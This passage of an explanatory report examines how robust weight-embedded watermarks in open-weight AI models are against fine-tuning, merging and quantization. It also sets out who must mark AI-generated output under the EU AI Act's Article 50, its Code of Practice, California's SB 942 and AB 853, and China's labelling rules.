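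The effect of a merge also depends on the merging method. TIES, another popular method, keeps the largest weight changes instead of averaging them all. When the researchers used it to merge a marked Llama with the unmarked original, even the ordinary distilled mark remained detectable in 70–82% of passages.

Merge-adversarial training did little to protect the watermark from fine-tuning. Before any merge, fine-tuning alone cut detection from about 98% to roughly 15–25% in the domain of the new training data, and to 28–40% outside it. The two training methods differed by only a few points. Fine-tuning a model this way without merging it afterwards would therefore still remove most of the watermark, even if the developer had used the new method.

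### A watermark that adapts to the model

Xue and colleagues tried to protect the watermark against fine-tuning directly. OpenMarkX, a platform for adding and testing watermarks in open-weight models, includes their method, OpenMark. In ordinary distillation, the student often learns a fixed rule imperfectly, while the detector still checks for the original rule. OpenMark replaces the fixed rule with a small neural network that uses the preceding ten words to decide which tokens to favour. It trains this network alongside the language model to produce a pattern that the model can learn, and the detector checks for that pattern.

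OpenMark also estimates which change to the weights would do most to erase the watermark. During training, it penalises the model if a small step in that direction weakens it.

On Llama 3 8B, OpenMark's detection rate started at 99% with a 5% false positive rate. It fell to 70% after 300 steps of fine-tuning on maths and to 37% after 1,500 steps, compared with 48% and 23% for the best earlier method. These figures aren't comparable with the results for OpenStamp and merge-adversarial training, which use a 1% false positive rate. At that rate, OpenMark's detection started at 92% and fell to 43% after 300 steps and 17% after 1,500. An equal merge with the unmarked original reduced detection to 28%, twice the rate for the best earlier method. Quantization reduced detection slightly more than in the other studies, to between 77% and 91% depending on the technique.

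Even the 1% figures can't be used for a ranking, because the studies used different models, training data and amounts of fine-tuning. Xue and colleagues also measured detection on continuations of general web text, where a watermark usually lasts longer than in text from the domain of the new training data. Their 17% may therefore overstate how much of the watermark would remain in the maths answers that users of the fine-tuned model want.

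## Who must mark the output of an open model: the European Union's rules and the wider debate

Fine-tuning can erase a watermark a developer built into a model's weights, and the person doing it may not notice. A law on marking therefore has to assign responsibility for unmarked output to the developer, whoever changed the model, or the company whose app runs it. The European Union puts the duty on those who offer a finished AI system. A company that publishes only weights has no duty to mark anything, although the experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice originally wanted such companies to build in a watermark.

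### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for the system.

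Providers' marking methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the limitations of each type of content, the cost, and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The article sets no minimum detection rate, so a text watermark that often fails on short passages doesn't automatically break the law. The article exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input.

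A separate rule, Article 50(4), covers visible labels. It requires deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems professionally, to disclose deepfakes and some published text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a deepfake on a personal Christmas card. The sender doesn't have to label it, but the provider of the image generator still has to mark it.

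The marking duty took effect on August 2, 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until December 2, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a page of questions and answers. The extra time comes from the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. Providers don't have to mark content that was available before August 2.

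### Systems, models and components

The AI Act exempts many free and open-source AI systems from its rules, but not from Article 50. The European Commission therefore concludes in paragraph 23 of its guidelines that providers of open-source systems must mark outputs as other providers do.

Article 50 covers systems, and a model is only one part of a system. Recital 97 of the Act gives a user interface as an example of what a developer must add to turn a model into a system. Under paragraph 24 of the guidelines, Article 50 does not cover free and open-source models, software, data and tools unless they amount to a system themselves. The Commission encourages their providers to support marking "insofar as this is proportionate and feasible".

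Paragraph 27 extends the same treatment to general-purpose and other generative models, whatever their licence, including those whose weights developers publish under licences too restrictive to count as open source. A company that builds a system on its own model may put the watermark in either the model or the system. Other model providers are again only encouraged to add a watermark, mainly to help the companies that build on their models.

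Providers of the largest models could have an indirect duty to mark outputs. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must reduce those risks, and the Commission writes that marking may, "where appropriate", be one of the measures. The Commission doesn't explain when marking would be appropriate for a model with downloadable weights. An inference-time watermark would do little for such a model, since users could leave it out.

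The Act also applies to providers outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU. But the Commission says that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use further down the chain shouldn't be enough on its own to bring a provider under the Act. All of this is the Commission's reading of the law in non-binding guidelines, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

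### How the Code of Practice changed

The technical detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign and use to show that they comply with the Act. Six independent experts led the drafting. In December 2025, *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure specifically for open models. Signatories that released open-weight models or systems would use "structural marking techniques encoded in the weights during model training" to help other companies that build systems on those models. Under another measure, all signatories that provide generative models would build in marking before release.

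The drafters knew that such a watermark would be weak. Their glossary described its security as "inherently limited", since anyone who downloads the model also receives the watermark's key, at least in implicit form. Weights that produce a mark must contain the information needed to produce it, but recovering that information from billions of weights is much harder than reading a key in a script. Christ and colleagues also proved that their mark is hard to remove under certain assumptions.

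The draft also barely addressed durability. Bontcheva and colleagues required robustness to common alterations of the output, such as cropping, compression and paraphrasing, but did not list fine-tuning, merging or quantization, which alter the model. A developer could arguably have met the requirement with a watermark that disappeared the first time somebody fine-tuned the model.

The next version, which the Commission published on March 5, 2026, no longer included the measure for open weights. Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers* reported the change as a relaxation of the rules for model providers. In the introduction to *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) explained that they had made some measures voluntary because those measures went beyond the scope of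 the Act. They didn't name the open-weight measure, but the explanation fits it well, since Article 50(2) doesn't mention models.

Under the new wording, signatories that provide generative models "are encouraged to implement relevant marking techniques at the model level". The second draft also required signatories to prohibit users from removing marks, but for systems and models under free and open licences, a notice in the documentation was enough.

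The Commission published the final Code on June 10, 2026, and marking at the model level remained voluntary. According to a summary by the Portuguese law firm PLMJ, the final text recommends that the model incorporate watermarking. The Commission says the Code separates mandatory measures from voluntary ones and adds no obligations to those in the Act.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code adequate. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* (2026) dates the Commission's opinion to July 8 and the Board's assessment to July 9. Signatories can therefore rely on the Code in every EU country to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign must show it in some other way. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) warns that non-signatories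 may receive more requests for information and may have to compare their own measures with the Code's.

By November 18, 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include several companies that publish model weights: Meta, Mistral, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere and Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators. Stability AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which also publish weights, are not on the list, and neither is Hugging Face. A signature commits a company to marking the output of its own systems, but it doesn't mean that the weights the company offers for download contain a watermark.

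### One model, three firms

Suppose Firm A publishes the weights of an image generator and Firm B builds an app on them. Firm C then fine-tunes B's system and offers the result under its own name.

A firm that publishes only a model's weights has no duty to mark the model's outputs. If the firm also runs a website where people can generate images, it is the provider of that system and must mark those images.

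Firm B is the app's provider, so it must mark every image the app produces. It may use a watermark that A has built into the weights, but it remains responsible if the watermark fails. The second draft by Bontcheva and colleagues would let B rely on A's watermark only if A had joined the Code and shown the authorities that its method complied. The draft would also require at least two layers of marking, which for images means digitally signed metadata as well as a watermark. Weights can't sign a file, so B's own software would have to add the metadata, and B could easily have the same software add an inference-time watermark.

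Firm C's case closely matches an example in the European Commission's guidelines. Under the guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a new system if it modifies another provider's generative system, "e.g. with new training data", and puts it into service under its own name. B remains responsible for the original. C can't assume that A's watermark is still there after fine-tuning, so it has to generate new images and run the detector on them, which it can do only if A has made the detector available.

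The answer is less clear if Firm A publishes its weights together with a script that generates images, as the developers of Stable Diffusion did in 2022. The weights and script together can turn a prompt into a picture, which suggests that they form a system, but the Commission counts both software and models as components. A desktop app that includes the weights would be a much clearer case of a system.

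Firm C might also publish only its fine-tuned weights. Like A, it would then have no duty to mark, even if its training had destroyed A's watermark.

The hardest case is a person at home who loads A's weights into a general-purpose program for running image models. On the Commission's reading, A has released one component and the program's developer has released another, so neither has provided a system. The user arguably becomes a provider by assembling a system for their own use, because the Act's exemption for personal activity covers only deployers. But an authority seems unlikely to enforce the rule against a person at home, which leaves the gap that NIST described.

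### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not in text. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. An October 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start date to August 2, 2026, the same date as the EU's.

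Under the Californian law, a company that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to keep the disclosure working. If it learns that a licensee has disabled the disclosure, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. These rules suit a business that knows its customers, but they fit open weights poorly because the developer usually doesn't know who has downloaded the weights, and common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 are irrevocable.

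AB 853 also places a duty on sites that offer the source code or weights of generative AI systems for download. From January 1, 2027, they may not knowingly make available a system that lacks the required disclosures. The EU has no equivalent, since Article 50 binds only providers and deployers. A Californian host will have to decide whether a watermark meets this requirement if users can switch it off by editing a script. The word "knowingly" limits the host's legal risk, but might also discourage it from testing the models it hosts.

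China's labelling measures took effect on September 1, 2025, and focus on online services. Services that generate content must add visible labels in many situations and put a hidden label in each file's metadata. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. Social media platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell users when content is, or may be, synthetic. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content and check how they label it. A developer that publishes weights without running a service doesn't fit easily into any of these groups.

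A platform that checks uploads could label an unmarked image if the image looks synthetic or the uploader admits that it is. Without a mark or an admission, the platform has to rely on passive detection, which produces false positives.

### Where the duty should fall

WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, urged the drafters of the EU Code to restore the measure on open weights. It argued that closed commercial systems will carry marks while no obligation will apply to individual and informal use of open weights, where "motivated disinformation actors" operate. WITNESS proposed that developers add a watermark during training, that people who fine-tune a model preserve it where technically feasible, and that hosting platforms make sure the models they distribute keep or gain one.

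WITNESS accepts that aggressive fine-tuning and merging can defeat current techniques, but it argues that imperfect techniques still create friction, and it sees their weaknesses as a reason to invest in better ones.

This friction would mostly affect people other than those running disinformation campaigns, who can choose from the many unmarked models already online. No rule about future releases will remove those copies. Even ordinary fine-tuning is often enough to remove a watermark. WITNESS's argument is stronger for casual users who run a model as released or in a quantized version. Their images and text would usually keep the mark, which would help platforms label everyday synthetic content.

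The part of the proposal about hosts is harder to carry out. To check the models it distributes, Hugging Face would need a working detector for every developer's watermark and would have to generate samples from each model. Adding a missing watermark would mean changing someone else's weights.

Many open-source developers don't want to be required to mark their models' output. WITNESS reports that their objections centred on technical feasibility and the limits of marks in weights, and calls these objections legitimate. A developer can't control what happens to a model after release, and no published method keeps a text watermark reliably detectable after fine-tuning. A developer might also be blamed for text from another model that had learned to imitate the developer's watermark.

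But these arguments are stronger against a strict duty than against any duty at all. Article 50(2) already requires only what is technically feasible, and lawmakers could apply the same standard to models. The computation needed is a minor obstacle, because adding a watermark to a trained image or language model can take far less than training it did. A rule could realistically require a watermark to survive quantization today, but not fine-tuning. Text is also harder to watermark than images, because a watermark can make the writing less natural.

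The EU's choice to put the duty on whoever offers the system has practical advantages. An app company can combine a watermark with signed metadata and replace a watermark that turns out to be weak, whereas a model developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Regulators also have an identifiable company to inspect. The weakness is that the duty doesn't cover someone who runs a model at home without a company's app. The European Commission encourages online platforms to preserve marks and help people detect synthetic content, but preserving marks doesn't help if the output was never marked.

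Another approach is to authenticate genuine content. Under C2PA, an industry standard, a camera or editing program can attach a signed record of how it made or changed a file. Open weights don't undermine this method, because someone with an unmarked image generator can't produce a trusted camera maker's signature without the maker's private key. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) explained that Google supports C2PA along with its own watermark, SynthID. Generative AI systems can also attach C2PA records to synthetic content.

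Signed records are as easy to lose as other metadata, and most genuine photographs don't have one, so a missing record is little evidence of where a picture came from. WITNESS warns that when only some content has labels, audiences tend to favour the labelled material. It is also concerned about privacy, and wants records to include the tools and operations used to make a file but leave out personal details unless the user chooses to add them. That would matter to people who film abuses and could be in danger if a file identified them.
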